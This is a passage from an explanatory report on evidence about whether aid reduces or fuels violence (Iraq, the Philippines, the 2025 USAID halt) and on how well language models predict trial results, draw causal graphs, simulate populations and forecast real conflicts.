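### Aid and violence in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines

Studies within single countries make sharper comparisons, but their answers also differ. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, studied a programme that gave American commanders in Iraq money for small local projects, such as repairs to water supplies. They tracked the programme's spending and the number of attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces in 104 districts, every six months from 2004 to 2008. The table shows how many more attacks per 1,000 residents were associated with each extra dollar of spending per resident.

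| Comparison | Change in attacks per dollar |
|---|---|
| Raw data | +0.021 |
| Adjusted for sect, income, unemployment and time | +0.012 |
| Changes within each district | −0.009 |
| The same, adjusted for earlier trends in violence | −0.011 |

The raw figure is positive because commanders spent more where they expected trouble. When Berman and colleagues compared each district with itself six months earlier, the estimate became negative. At average spending of about $10.50 per resident, the last estimate implies about 0.12 fewer attacks per 1,000 people, or a fifth of the average. But nobody assigned the money at random, so if commanders moved it to districts they could tell were about to calm down, the programme would look more effective than it was.

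Spending reduced violence more when projects were small and after the American troop surge began in 2007. Berman and colleagues think that services win over civilians, who then tell soldiers where the insurgents are. This would work only if soldiers were nearby and could act on the information. Child, in *Hearts and minds cannot be bought*, found that the same American programme had no discernible effect on violence in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2009.

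An aid programme in the Philippines seems to have made violence worse. Crost, Felter and Johnston (2012), in *Aid Under Fire*, studied a $180 million village development programme, funded by the World Bank, that was open only to the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province. Municipalities just inside and just outside that limit were much alike, so comparing them is close to comparing the winners and losers of a lottery. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The two groups had suffered almost the same number of casualties in the year before the programme.

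Eligibility for the programme added between 0.07 and 0.11 casualties a month per municipality, in a sample that averaged 0.08. If the effect was the same in all 184 participating municipalities, the programme caused between 470 and 720 extra casualties over three years. Most of the increase came in the six months before the programme's official start, when officials were explaining it to residents and no money had arrived. Insurgents started most of the violence, and government forces suffered most of the losses. The insurgents may have been trying to sabotage a programme that would make the government more popular, or to frighten officials into paying them off.

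This is strong evidence, but it applies best to places near the poverty limit. Casualties were lower in the very poorest municipalities, so the total may be too high. Crost and colleagues mention an earlier study, based on newspaper reports, that found the same programme *reduced* casualties in one of the country's conflicts. They consider the military records they used much more complete.

In 2017 the political scientist Christoph Zürcher published a systematic review of aid and violence. According to Christian and Barrett, Zürcher found 9,413 relevant studies, of which only 19 had a plausible way to separate cause from effect. He concluded that aid in conflict zones is more likely to increase violence than to reduce it. Aid tended to reduce violence in places that were already fairly secure, and to increase it where armed groups could steal the aid or sabotage the projects.

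A more recent natural experiment began in January 2025, when the US government abruptly halted USAID's work for reasons unrelated to conditions in Africa. *Aiding peace or conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) compares African regions that had relied heavily on the agency with those that hadn't. Harris Public Policy's summary, *Sudden USAID cuts fueled rising conflict across Africa, new study finds* (2026), reports that among the 870 regions studied, conflict events rose by about 12% in the more dependent ones, where the trend had been no different from elsewhere in the 11 months before the halt.

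*Aid, Interrupted* (Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava, 2026) made a similar comparison between 44 whole countries. Battles rose by 12% in the more aid-dependent half, and militia attacks on civilians rose several months later, but the paper found no clear effect on all types of conflict combined. According to the Center for Global Development, an earlier draft put the rise in conflict events at roughly 5%. Both studies found an increase in fighting, but they differ on how broad it was.

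These results are consistent with the Philippine ones. Families lose incomes and clinics they had come to rely on when aid stops suddenly, while a new programme gives rebels something to attack. A ministry therefore can't estimate the effect of sending food by taking the effect found in a study of cutting it off and reversing the sign.

### When an effect carries over to a new place

Some differences between places are easy to correct for. If an effect depends only on a feature z that analysts can measure, they can reweight the trial's results to match the new place:

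effect in the new place = Σ (effect at z) × (share of the new place at z).

In the peacekeeping example, violence fell by 20 points in tense districts and by 10 in calm ones. In a neighbouring country where only a quarter of districts are tense, the expected fall is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10, or 12.5 points.

This works only if tense districts respond alike in both countries and the trial included every kind of district that matters. Crost and colleagues suggest that aid worked better in Iraq because the projects were small, quick and tied to military operations, so insurgents had little chance to plan against them. In the Philippines, a civilian agency announced large projects months ahead. If insurgents in Iraq never had that much warning, reweighting the Iraqi results could not have predicted what happened in the Philippines.

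The ministry needs an explanation of the Iraq estimate to know which differences between Iraq and its own region matter. If the explanation is that civilians pass information to soldiers, the ministry can ask whether there are soldiers near the border, whether residents trust them, and whether militias will hear about the convoys first. An AI system can help by listing such conditions for each study and checking them against the region. Its list is only as reliable as the explanation, though, and nobody has run a trial that varied the amount of warning while keeping everything else about the aid the same.

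### How well people and AI predict trial results

Ministries would need fewer policy trials if experts could reliably predict the results. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of 15 versions of an online typing task, each with a different incentive. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Highly cited experts did no better than the others. Experts were better than non-experts at predicting the size of the results, but no better at ranking the 15 versions.

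Real behaviour over several weeks was harder to predict. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 54 programmes, all designed by scientists to encourage exercise, on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Only 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, and only 8% had a measurable effect after the four-week programmes ended. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would do best. The most effective one offered a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout.

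In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, answer as if it were the participants in 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in its training data, so memory can't explain the result. GPT-4 was much less accurate on a separate set of very large trials, especially those that measured behaviour in the field.

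A high correlation shows that a model ranks effects well, but not that it gets their size right, because a forecaster who doubled every effect would still have a perfect correlation. GPT-4's predictions were too large, and Hewitt and colleagues got the best fit by shrinking them by almost half. The ranking is enough for choosing between two survey messages, but a ministry weighing costs against benefits also needs the size. If aid averts only half as much harm as predicted, the break-even risk doubles, so a ministry that trusted the prediction would act too often.

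Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 and probably predict survey experiments better, but that wouldn't show how well they predict the effects of aid on armed groups. Models have more text to learn from about how Americans answer questions than about how militia commanders react to news of a food convoy. The 70 experiments also covered attitudes that change within minutes, and no opponent was trying to sabotage the study.

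Memorization is a bigger problem for policy trials than for surveys, because there are few good trials and the best are famous. A model that correctly predicts harm in the Philippines may have been trained on the paper that reported it. The USAID shutdown offers a cleaner test for any model whose training ended before January 2025, but the examiner would still have to decide whether the right answer is a 12% rise in all conflict or no clear change.

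### What an AI system takes from the literature

An AI system asked about food aid and war will easily find Nunn and Qian's article, which has "food aid" and "civil conflict" in its title, appeared in a leading journal and gives a precise number. Christian and Barrett's critique is easier to miss because its final title, about spurious regressions and the causes of conflict, no longer mentions food aid. A system that searches by topic or counts citations could copy the arrow from aid to conflict into its causal graph without finding the critique.

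Counting studies wouldn't help either. If only 19 of 9,413 studies could plausibly isolate a cause, then most of a model's training text on aid and violence describes where aid went. In Iraq, that kind of evidence gave the wrong sign for aid's effect on violence.

For each causal arrow that matters to the decision, the ministry should therefore ask the system which study supports it, what served as random assignment in that study, and whether anyone has reanalysed the data. It should also ask for a range of effects and which places produced the highest and lowest estimates. For food aid in a contested border region, a range that reflects the evidence would include negative values. A system that gives a single positive number has either found evidence that Zürcher's review missed or left out studies with contrary results.

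Studies from elsewhere can improve a plan even when their numbers don't apply locally. The ministry may try the aid first in a few districts chosen by lot. In the Philippines, most of the extra casualties occurred before aid deliveries began, so the ministry should start counting attacks before it announces the programme.

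## Benchmark tests of AI-written causal models and simulated populations

Good trials of aid in conflict zones are rare, so an AI system asked about the border region must build most of its causal model from other sources. It can draw on its training text to state the causes directly, as a graph, a diagram or a research plan. Or it can simulate the region's inhabitants, so that the ministry can see what happens in the simulation when food arrives. Researchers have tested both methods.

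### Causal graphs drawn from variable names

The simplest way to build a causal model with a language model uses no data. Someone gives the language model a list of variables, such as food aid, grain prices, anger, recruitment and violence, and asks whether the first variable in each pair changes the second, the second changes the first, or neither. Ten variables make 45 pairs. A program then draws an arrow for each effect in the answers. This tends to produce too many arrows, because an answer can be correct even when the effect is only indirect.

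Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly identified which variable causes the other for 97% of the pairs, such as altitude and temperature, in a standard benchmark. This was 13 percentage points better than earlier methods. But they also found that the models could reproduce parts of the benchmark from memory. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued in *Causal Parrots* that language models mostly repeat causal statements from their training text.

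Hiding the variables' names is one way to separate reasoning from recall. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) described which of several lettered variables were correlated and asked whether a causal claim followed. The 17 models they tested did little better than guessing. Extra training helped only until the researchers changed the letters or the phrasing. Those models are now very old, and recent agents can identify causes among variables with meaningless names if they can run enough experiments. But when a ministry supplies only a list of real variable names, an AI still has to rely mainly on recall.

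Recall is often good enough for a link such as drought ruining harvests. It is much less useful for the arrow from food aid to violence, because published studies disagree about whether aid increases or reduces violence. If the ministry also supplies data, it can rename "food aid" as "V7" and ask the model again. If the arrow disappears, the model had based it on the name and not on the ministry's data.

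### Diagrams built from a written account

Tests of causal loop diagrams have measured a narrower skill, translating a text into a diagram. In *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models short passages about things with made-up names, so that the models couldn't rely on memory. They checked the arrows and their signs, and whether the models followed instructions about the diagram. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best, scoring 92.9% overall. An older model, GPT-4o, found all the links but had trouble with signs when the text described decreases. If fewer convoys lead to fewer recruits, the arrow needs a plus sign because the two move in the same direction.

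Even a perfect score on this test, or on Leitch's more recent ones, would show only that the diagram matches the text. If the text is an aid agency's account of its own programme, the agency's mistakes will be in the diagram too. A written account also seldom gives the numbers that a stock-flow model needs.

### Planning a study of a real policy

A ministry that doubts an arrow in a causal model needs a way to check it against real events. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *InterveneBench*, tested whether language models can plan such a check. They collected 744 published studies of real policies, in fields from housing to public health. For each study, they told the model about the policy, its institutional setting and the research aim, but gave it no causal graph or data. The model had to choose a method, groups to compare, an outcome and control variables, and state the assumptions behind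 its plan. A grading program compared the plan with the published one and scored it from 0 to 1, giving credit for partial matches.

The main results cover only the 74 studies published in 2025, to make it less likely that the models remembered them from training. But economists often circulate papers for years before publication, so the models, all from 2025, may have seen some of them. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 0.578, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.544 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.539. Kimi K2 came last at 0.415. GPT-5.1 was better at naming the outcome and the control variables than at choosing a method, defining the groups or explaining its reasoning. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models pick out the relevant parts of a policy but often fail to combine them into a coherent plan.

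The models scored especially poorly at choosing a method. Of the 74 studies in the test set, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed in places with a policy and in places without it. A system that always proposed this method would have been right 57% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 0.493, and the best of the other models scored 0.541.

Dividing the work among seven agents raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.665 and improved every other model's score by at least 15%. One agent set out a theory, another chose the method, others wrote the analysis and ran it on invented data, and a critic sent back faulty plans.

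These scores measure agreement with published research, which can be wrong. If the benchmark had included Nunn and Qian's study of food aid and war, which relied on wheat harvests, a model that proposed another method to avoid the problem with slow trends would have lost marks. The benchmark also grades only the plan, not the resulting estimate. Current models would probably score much higher, and they can often run the analysis too. But they may have been trained on the 2025 papers, so a fair retest would need newer ones.

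### How a simulated population produces an effect

The program behind a simulated population repeats a loop:

1. **Persona.** Each agent gets a short description, such as a grain trader of 45 with two sons and a low opinion of the government.
2. **Observation.** Ordinary code works out what the agent can see at that moment, such as today's price and a rumour about a convoy.
3. **Action.** The language model reads the persona and the observation and picks an action, such as selling grain or holding it back.
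4. **Aggregation.** The code carries out everyone's actions, updates the prices and the number of fighters, and starts the next round.

Because the agents' choices are partly random, the researcher runs the loop many times with the aid and many times without it, then compares the average outcomes.

### REFLEX: judging an effect and reproducing it

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct test of whether this works. Its benchmark, REFLEX, contains 30 tasks based on classic experiments with people, on subjects such as punishing free-riders, gossip, online ratings and the spread of habits through a network. Each task changes one thing, for example whether members of a group can punish each other.

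The researchers tested eight models in two ways. In the first, the model read a description of the experiment and predicted the direction of the effect. In the second, small groups of agents run by the same model went through the experiment with and without the change. They repeated the simulation five times with different personas. The agents never saw the original paper's title or the expected result.

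The net directional score is the share of results that go in the same direction as the human study, minus the share that go in the opposite direction. Results with no effect add nothing. A perfect record scores 1, coin-flipping averages 0, and getting everything backwards scores −1. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, did best on both tests. In an average run through the 30 tasks, its agents produced 19.8 effects in the right direction, 4.0 null effects and 6.2 reversed ones:

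(19.8 − 6.2) / 30 = 0.453.

When asked directly, the same model was right on 27.6 tasks and wrong on 2.2, which gives (27.6 − 2.2) / 30 = 0.847.

| Model | Score when asked directly | Score by simulation | Simulated effects in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.847 | 0.453 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.800 | 0.293 | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.753 | 0.287 | 29% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.713 | 0.200 | 35% |
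| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.707 | 0.260 | 29% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.680 | 0.307 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.647 | 0.260 | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.533 | 0.140 | 35% |

Every model did better when asked directly than through simulation. On this evidence, a ministry that wants only the direction of an effect should ask the model directly instead of running a simulation. Reversed effects, shown in the last column, are the most worrying errors because they lead to harmful advice. Even the best model's agents reversed about one effect in five.

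The scores for direct questions probably overstate the models' ability, however. In 27 of the 30 tasks, the correct answer was that the change raises the outcome, so someone who always gave that answer would score (27 − 3) / 30, or 0.80, the same as Claude Sonnet 5 and higher than six of the other models. The experiments are also famous, so the models' training data probably covers many of them. The models might do much worse at judging a new intervention in an unfamiliar region.

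Zheng and colleagues also checked that their artificial worlds could produce the right effects. They told GLM-5.3 exactly how each world worked and had it write fixed rules for the agents, which ordinary code then followed. The rules scored 0.853, nearly twice as high as the same model's agents. This supports the case for explicit models, but it doesn't show that the rules contain anything the model didn't already predict. A model that already predicts that punishment raises contributions can write rules that produce that effect, and GLM-5.3 scored almost the same, 0.847, when asked directly. The ministry shouldn't treat such a simulation as independent support for the model's direct answers, but it can read the rules and dispute them.

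### Why matching beliefs need not give matching effects

A simulation can fail even if the agents believe exactly what real people believe. Let m be 1 with the policy and 0 without it. Let Q(z | m) be the share of people with belief z, and ρ(a | z, m) the chance that someone with that belief takes action a. The share of people who take the action is then

P(a | m) = Σ ρ(a | z, m) × Q(z | m),

where the sum runs over all the beliefs. Two populations with the same Q can still have a different ρ.

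Suppose a quarter of people think cooperating benefits them, and a policy raises that share to three-quarters. Among humans, those who think so cooperate and the rest don't, so the cooperation rate rises from 1/4 to 3/4, an effect of 1/2. The simulated agents hold the same beliefs in the same proportions, but they always cooperate because their training has made them agreeable. Their cooperation rate is 1 with or without the policy, so the simulated effect is zero.

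The ratings task produced a very similar result. People are more likely to upvote a comment that already has an upvote, and the model described this effect correctly when asked. But when 12 of its agents were shown a comment about longer library hours, all 12 upvoted it, whether its starting score was −1, 0 or +1. If the agents in the ministry's simulation were too polite to join a militia, food aid would look useless, because there would be no violence for it to prevent.

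Simulated agents can match people's actions as well as their beliefs and still respond differently to an intervention. In a second proof, two players each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first player always repeats their first choice. If the second player can't see that choice, they repeat their own, and the two match half the time. If they can see it, a human copies it and an agent chooses the opposite. In both populations, with or without the information, each player chooses 1 half the time, so a comparison of individual behaviour would find no difference. Yet the information raises the chance that the players' second choices match from 1/2 to 1 among the humans and lowers it from 1/2 to 0 among the agents.

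A good record of predicting survey answers can't validate a simulated war economy, because people answer surveys separately, while traders and militiamen react to each other.

### Long causal chains and the bias cascade

Zheng and colleagues call the build-up of such errors a bias cascade. If they are right, simulations should do worse when an effect passes through more steps. They sorted the tasks into four levels, ranging from tasks where a single action settles the outcome to tasks where the outcome depends on agents anticipating each other or on knowledge passing between generations. Simulations of longer chains did reproduce the human results less well.

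One of the failures shows how the errors can add up. In the human study, a habit spread further through a clustered network, where friends know each other, than through a random one. In one simulated run, half of the agents who heard about the habit in each network adopted it. But in the clustered network, the agents linking the clusters declined, so only 8 of its 14 agents heard about the habit, compared with all 14 in the random network. Final adoption was 29% in the clustered network and 50% in the random one, the reverse of the human result.

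The overall pattern is only moderate evidence for a cascade. The researchers assigned the levels by hand, and long chains may differ from short ones in other ways. The pattern also appeared only in runs where the model had judged the direction correctly. In one clear exception, a highest-level task on groups that solve problems with occasional contact, all eight models' agents got the direction right every time. In another, a level-two task about voluntary entry to a shared project, 90% of the effects were reversed.

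Even so, the effect of food aid on violence looks hard to simulate. The aid would act through prices, anger and recruitment over many months, and news of the convoys would spread by word of mouth. Tasks about networks and communication had the lowest average score of any subject (0.011), while tasks about markets and reputation had the highest (0.533), so a simulation of grain prices might deserve more trust than one of the fighting.

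Several attempts to improve GLM-5.3's simulations made no significant difference. Adding background material about the classic studies didn't help, and neither did doubling the number of agents. Giving the agents the model's own prediction, whether correct or incorrect, raised the score only to 0.520, which is within the range of chance. Drawing different personas from a pool of 2,185 survey respondents also had no detectable effect, although the pool may not have been very varied.

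When the researchers reworded the shared instruction that told the agents to play a role, the score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 across five versions with roughly the same meaning. A ministry can't choose the best wording in advance, because it doesn't know the true effect in its own region.

### How much a sentence can change

In September 2026, Liu, Shang and colleagues measured the influence of wording in more detail in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. They added one sentence to every agent's persona, such as a statement that the agent dislikes ending up with less than the others, and compared the simulation with an otherwise identical one that lacked the sentence.

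Their largest test used a public-goods game in which four players each receive 20 credits per round and decide how many to put into a shared project. Each credit contributed returns 0.4 credits to each player, so the group receives 1.6 credits but the contributor loses 0.6. Players can also pay to punish each other. The researchers tested five sentences, each in 26 wordings, across 268 configurations of model and text. Each configuration had one baseline run and five others, for a total of 1,608 runs on four language models.

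Without any added sentence, agents contributed something in 84.8% of their decisions. The table shows how each sentence changed that figure on average.

| What the added sentence told agents | Expected effect | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Take whatever leaves you the most credits | Fall | −78.6 |
| You won't meet these people again | Fall | −11.5 |
| Give about what you expect others to give | Rise | +12.0 |
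| You dislike ending up with less than others | Rise | +0.4 |
| You will pay to make a point | Rise | −2.7 |

The instruction to maximise credits had the expected effect in every wording, but dislike of inequality had no consistent effect. Half of its 26 wordings raised contributions and half lowered them, so the average effect was close to zero. Moving the sentence about inequality from the end of the persona to near the beginning changed its effect from almost nothing to a fall of about 10 points. The same move shrank the effect of expecting others to give by about two-thirds.

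Running more simulations only partly solves this. The strongest of the five effects was obvious with as few as four configurations. But when Liu and colleagues drew random samples of 20 configurations, only 52% of the samples led to the same verdicts on all five sentences as the full set. With samples of 40, 80% did. A thousand runs of a single wording would give a very precise estimate, but only of that wording's effect.

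Background instructions can determine the result before any policy is tested. When the researchers told agents to maximise their final earnings, contributions fell close to zero, so the researchers switched to a neutral instruction. In another of their simulations, about households moving out of a neighbourhood, agents who could take as many actions as they liked chatted and did chores, and households decided to move in only one of six runs. When agents had to pick a single action, households decided to move in all six runs. A ministry should ask for several versions of both the instructions and the personas, and check whether the effect keeps the same sign.

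A simulation can also give the expected result for the wrong reason. In a fourth kind of world, a sentence about imitating others raised contributions by 1.76 credits, but the increase was already there in the first round, before the agents had seen anyone else's contribution, so it did not come from cooperation spreading between them. In the public-goods game, the sentence about paying to make a point more than tripled the number of punishments, but contributions became slightly less frequent, and agents who had just been punished gave no more than anyone else. Humans in the original experiment kept contributing when they could punish each other, whereas the agents' contributions declined over time.

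The ministry should therefore check the agents' logs as well as the final figure. If food aid reduces violence in the simulation before any food arrives, or without changing recruitment, the explanation given for the result is wrong.

### Simulations compared with official statistics

The best case for simulated populations comes from *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its platform builds agents from census and survey data, gives them the news and economic figures available at each date, and simulates them over months or years.

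In one study, GPT-4o simulated 5,000 American households answering a monthly survey on consumer confidence, and a statistical method extended their answers to a larger population. From January 2020 to March 2026, the simulated index correlated at 0.96 with the official one. It had smaller errors than 12 statistical baselines and did particularly well when confidence changed suddenly, as in the COVID crash. Similar simulations also beat the baselines for the European Union and Japan.

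Blending each month's figure with the official figure for the month before helped the simulation. In a separate American test, removing the blending nearly doubled the average error, from 1.36 points to 2.53. Removing the personas raised it further, to 3.48, so the agents did improve accuracy. GPT-4o's training data may also have included the outcomes for many of the months tested. The researchers therefore tested the simulation on three months that fell after the model's stated knowledge cutoff, and it still beat the best baseline, with an average error of 2.74 points against 3.53. This result is encouraging, but three months is a small sample.

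A simulation of 300 manufacturing firms was tested over a longer period, estimating an American index of business conditions for 32 months after the language model's stated cutoff. Its average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for assuming no change from the previous month. It got the direction of change right 58.6% of the time, compared with 51.7% for market forecasters. Those percentages match being right 17 and 15 times out of 29, so the advantage may be luck.

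Other comparisons are less informative than they look. A simulation of German car buyers came within half a percentage point of each brand's real market share on average, but the researchers had used the real shares to adjust the simulated ones. In a simulation of Twitter users during the MeToo movement, agents took the same stance as their real counterparts 97% of the time, but their F1 score was only 0.34. If that figure averages the scores for supporting, neutral and opposing users, as is common, always guessing the majority stance would score about 0.33.

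The same study had a stronger result in simulations of MeToo and two other American movements, where language models played 300 influential users and simple rules governed 700 ordinary ones. In all 15 comparisons, simulated public opinion followed the real course more closely than when rules governed everyone. For MeToo, the best correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.72. A ministry might likewise simulate a few commanders and traders in detail and use simple, published equations for the rest.

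The Chicago study is closer to public policy. It placed 19,235 weighted agents in the city's 781 census tracts and used DeepSeek-V3 to simulate whether and where households moved. Zhang and colleagues started from the real 2010 map and moved 15% of households at random. This lowered the dissimilarity index for Black and white residents, the share of either group that would have to move for the two to be evenly spread, from 0.835 to 0.716. After 15 rounds, the index had risen to 0.782, reversing a little over half of the drop. Without race in the agents' instructions, segregation fell further after the random moves.

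This shows that the agents recreate a known pattern when they start close to it and the designers have limited their movement to stop them overshooting. It doesn't show what a new housing policy would do. None of the platform's seven case studies compares the simulated effect of an intervention with a measured one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and write that claims about real-world effects need outside validation.

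### Tests that would justify more trust

Critics of simulated populations mostly object to the evidence that researchers accept. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) distinguish whether a simulation reproduces a pattern from whether it does so by a plausible mechanism. A slide rule, for example, multiplies correctly but doesn't show how people multiply. Zhao and colleagues found that papers on simulated populations often treat believable agents as evidence about the whole society. They propose a four-level scale of plausibility and a checklist, with which researchers would define the pattern they want to explain and state which parts of the simulation correspond to which real causes. A ministry could request the same information and reject a simulation in which nothing corresponds to the looting of convoys.

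Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, add that many policies work through the agents' surroundings rather than conversation. Food aid, for example, changes prices, roadblocks and what there is to steal. If the code has no market and no roads, the designer can only tell the agents that aid has arrived, and the consequences will come from the language model's predictions. Li and Tao want designers to specify who sees what, who acts when, and how each action changes the shared world. They also criticise researchers who present a few convincing transcripts without showing how much results vary between runs.

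Goyal and colleagues propose a more exacting test. They ask researchers to simulate interventions whose real effects are already known, such as bans on online forums, and check both outcome rates. Let p₁ be the chance of harm without the intervention and p₀ the chance with it. In their invented example, 30% of online discussions turn into severe harassment without a bot that replies to uncivil messages, and 8% do with it. Two questions then have very different answers:

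- Of the discussions that turned nasty without the bot, how many would it have saved? 1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 0.08/0.30, or 73%.
- Of the discussions that stayed civil with the bot, how many needed it? 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 1 − 0.70/0.92, or 24%.

The first figure is the share of harm averted, labelled e in the ministry's decision rule. A consultant could make the bot sound vital or marginal by choosing which figure to quote. Both formulas assume that the intervention never makes any individual case worse. If it does, the true values are higher than the formulas give, because the bot must have saved extra discussions to offset the ones it ruined. Food aid probably does make some cases worse, so the ministry should look at how effects vary across simulated districts as well as at the average.

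Better models may pass such tests, but general ability doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In REFLEX, MiniMax M2.7 came sixth when asked directly and second in simulation, and the task explained far more of the variation in results than the model did. REFLEX tested eight recent general-purpose models, mostly smaller or cheaper ones, such as GPT-6 Luna instead of the flagship GPT-6 Astra. Models trained on records of real human choices might avoid the tendency to agree with everything.

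A suitable test for the ministry would be the Philippine village programme, where attacks rose before any money arrived. The simulation's designers could change the names and details to make the real case harder for the model to recall, fix the instructions in advance, and run the programme with and without the months of public meetings. If simulated attacks don't rise before the money arrives, the ministry shouldn't rely on the simulated insurgents to show how militias would respond to its trucks.

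## AI forecasts and advice tested on real conflicts

A language model may remember how a past war went, so a fair test of its forecasts has to use events from after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. According to research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), telling a model to ignore what it remembers doesn't reliably work. Even a war that began after the cutoff can be a poor test if the model can search the web or is given articles that were updated after publication.

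### The 2026 war in the Middle East

Li and colleagues tested five models on the war that began when Israel and the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026. All five models had finished training before the war began. The researchers picked 11 points in time between February 27 and March 6 and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would attack the Gulf states. At each point, they gave the models news articles published up to then and asked for a probability. They left at least a week for each event to happen.

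The score for each answer was 1 minus the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% would score 0.5.

| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak and first retaliation | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to new countries and targets | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |
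| All | 42 | 0.72 |

The models were better at tracing the economic consequences of an attack than at interpreting ambiguous political intentions. This fits results from simulated populations, which performed better on markets than on networks and communication. If this pattern holds generally, the ministry could trust an AI system's causal link from food aid to grain prices more than its link from anger to recruitment.

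The economic questions may have been easier, though, which could explain part of the difference. One was whether attacks on tankers and refineries could make oil prices volatile, which few people would have doubted. The political score also rests on only seven questions, and it would rise from 0.67 to 0.73 without the lowest-scoring one, which was about whether bodies such as the EU or the UN would push for negotiations. On the other hand, the models' lowest economic score (0.34) was on whether international navies would escort merchant ships, which depended on a political decision.

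The scoring method also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.58, and one who says 100% can expect 0.70. A proper scoring rule, such as one based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, would favour saying 70%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold answers can inflate the scores, and they treat the scores as secondary to their reading of the models' reasoning.

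Some of the probabilities were hard to reconcile. Judging by the scores, on the eve of the war GPT-5.4 gave a 75% chance that the United States would strike Iran and a 60% chance that it would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action, while Gemini 3.1 Flash gave 75% and 65%. The researchers asked each question separately, so the answers did not have to be consistent. A ministry can easily check for this by asking opposite questions about the same event.

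Later information also seems to have leaked into the test. At the point just after the first strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the chance of Iranian retaliation at 95%. It cited Iranian missile strikes that had already hit American bases in five countries, and the choice of a new supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to March 3. Most likely, news sites had updated some articles without changing their original dates. It isn't clear how many answers this affected, but it would tend to make the scores too high.

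The study's question about retaliation came closest to an interventional claim, since it asked how Iran would respond to an action by others. Iran did retaliate, so the forecasts were good, but nobody could observe what Iran would have done without the strikes.

### Forecasts for wars that get little coverage

Most conflicts get much less news coverage than the war with Iran did. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, compared news coverage across 22 countries by dividing the number of English-language news articles by the number of events in ACLED, a database of political violence and protests. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had about 64, a 224-fold difference.

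Nemkova then gave two models the name of a country and a 30-day period and asked whether deaths would rise to more than 130% of their recent level. Llama 3.3 70B answered yes in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries, though deaths escalated in only a quarter of them. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from the four most-covered countries, so it missed all five escalations. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

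Nemkova concludes that the models were categorizing countries instead of forecasting. I think that's fair, but the task gave them little basis for forecasting. A model given only the country and the date has almost nothing to distinguish one month from the next, unless it learned about the events in training. Always answering "no" would also have been right in 115 of the 120 most-covered cases. Those cases came from four countries, two of which, Poland and Belarus, had no escalations.

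Media coverage may not explain the pattern either. The country-by-country results imply that Llama also answered yes every month for Ukraine and for Israel, the most-covered country in the study. It may have been responding to a country's reputation for violence. Nemkova acknowledges that the study can't establish the cause, since the models' training data aren't public.

In a second test, the models also received the number of ACLED events in each of three recent months. The table gives F1 scores for all 660 cases.

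| Forecaster | Country and date only | With event counts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.374 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0.168 |
| Always answering yes | 0.333 | – |

A logistic regression with no input identifying the country scored 0.402. But it had better information for this task. It used 11 measures of the latest month's violence, including whether deaths were already rising, while the language models had only counts of events from before that month.

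The data improved some results even where F1 scores fell. In the least-covered countries, Llama predicted 70 escalations instead of 210, and 21 of the 70 were right. Its precision rose from 25% to 30% and its share of correct answers from 25% to 61%, though always answering no would have been right 75% of the time. Its F1 score fell because it missed 32 of the 53 escalations. GPT-4o got worse in these countries, with lower precision and much lower recall. In the four most-covered countries, the data helped GPT-4o find three of the five escalations.

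Giving models data seemed more helpful in an earlier comparison. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 to forecast violence in five countries, with and without news summaries and weekly death counts from the previous three months. They report that the extra material helped GPT-4 but not Llama 2.

Part of that finding is doubtful. In the published tables, GPT-4's results for Israel with the data are identical to Llama 2's results without it, to four decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error. GPT-4's results for Ethiopia are identical with and without the data, although the text reports an improvement. Among the other three countries, the data nearly halved GPT-4's average error in predicting deaths for Iran, made almost no difference for Sudan and increased the error for Somalia.

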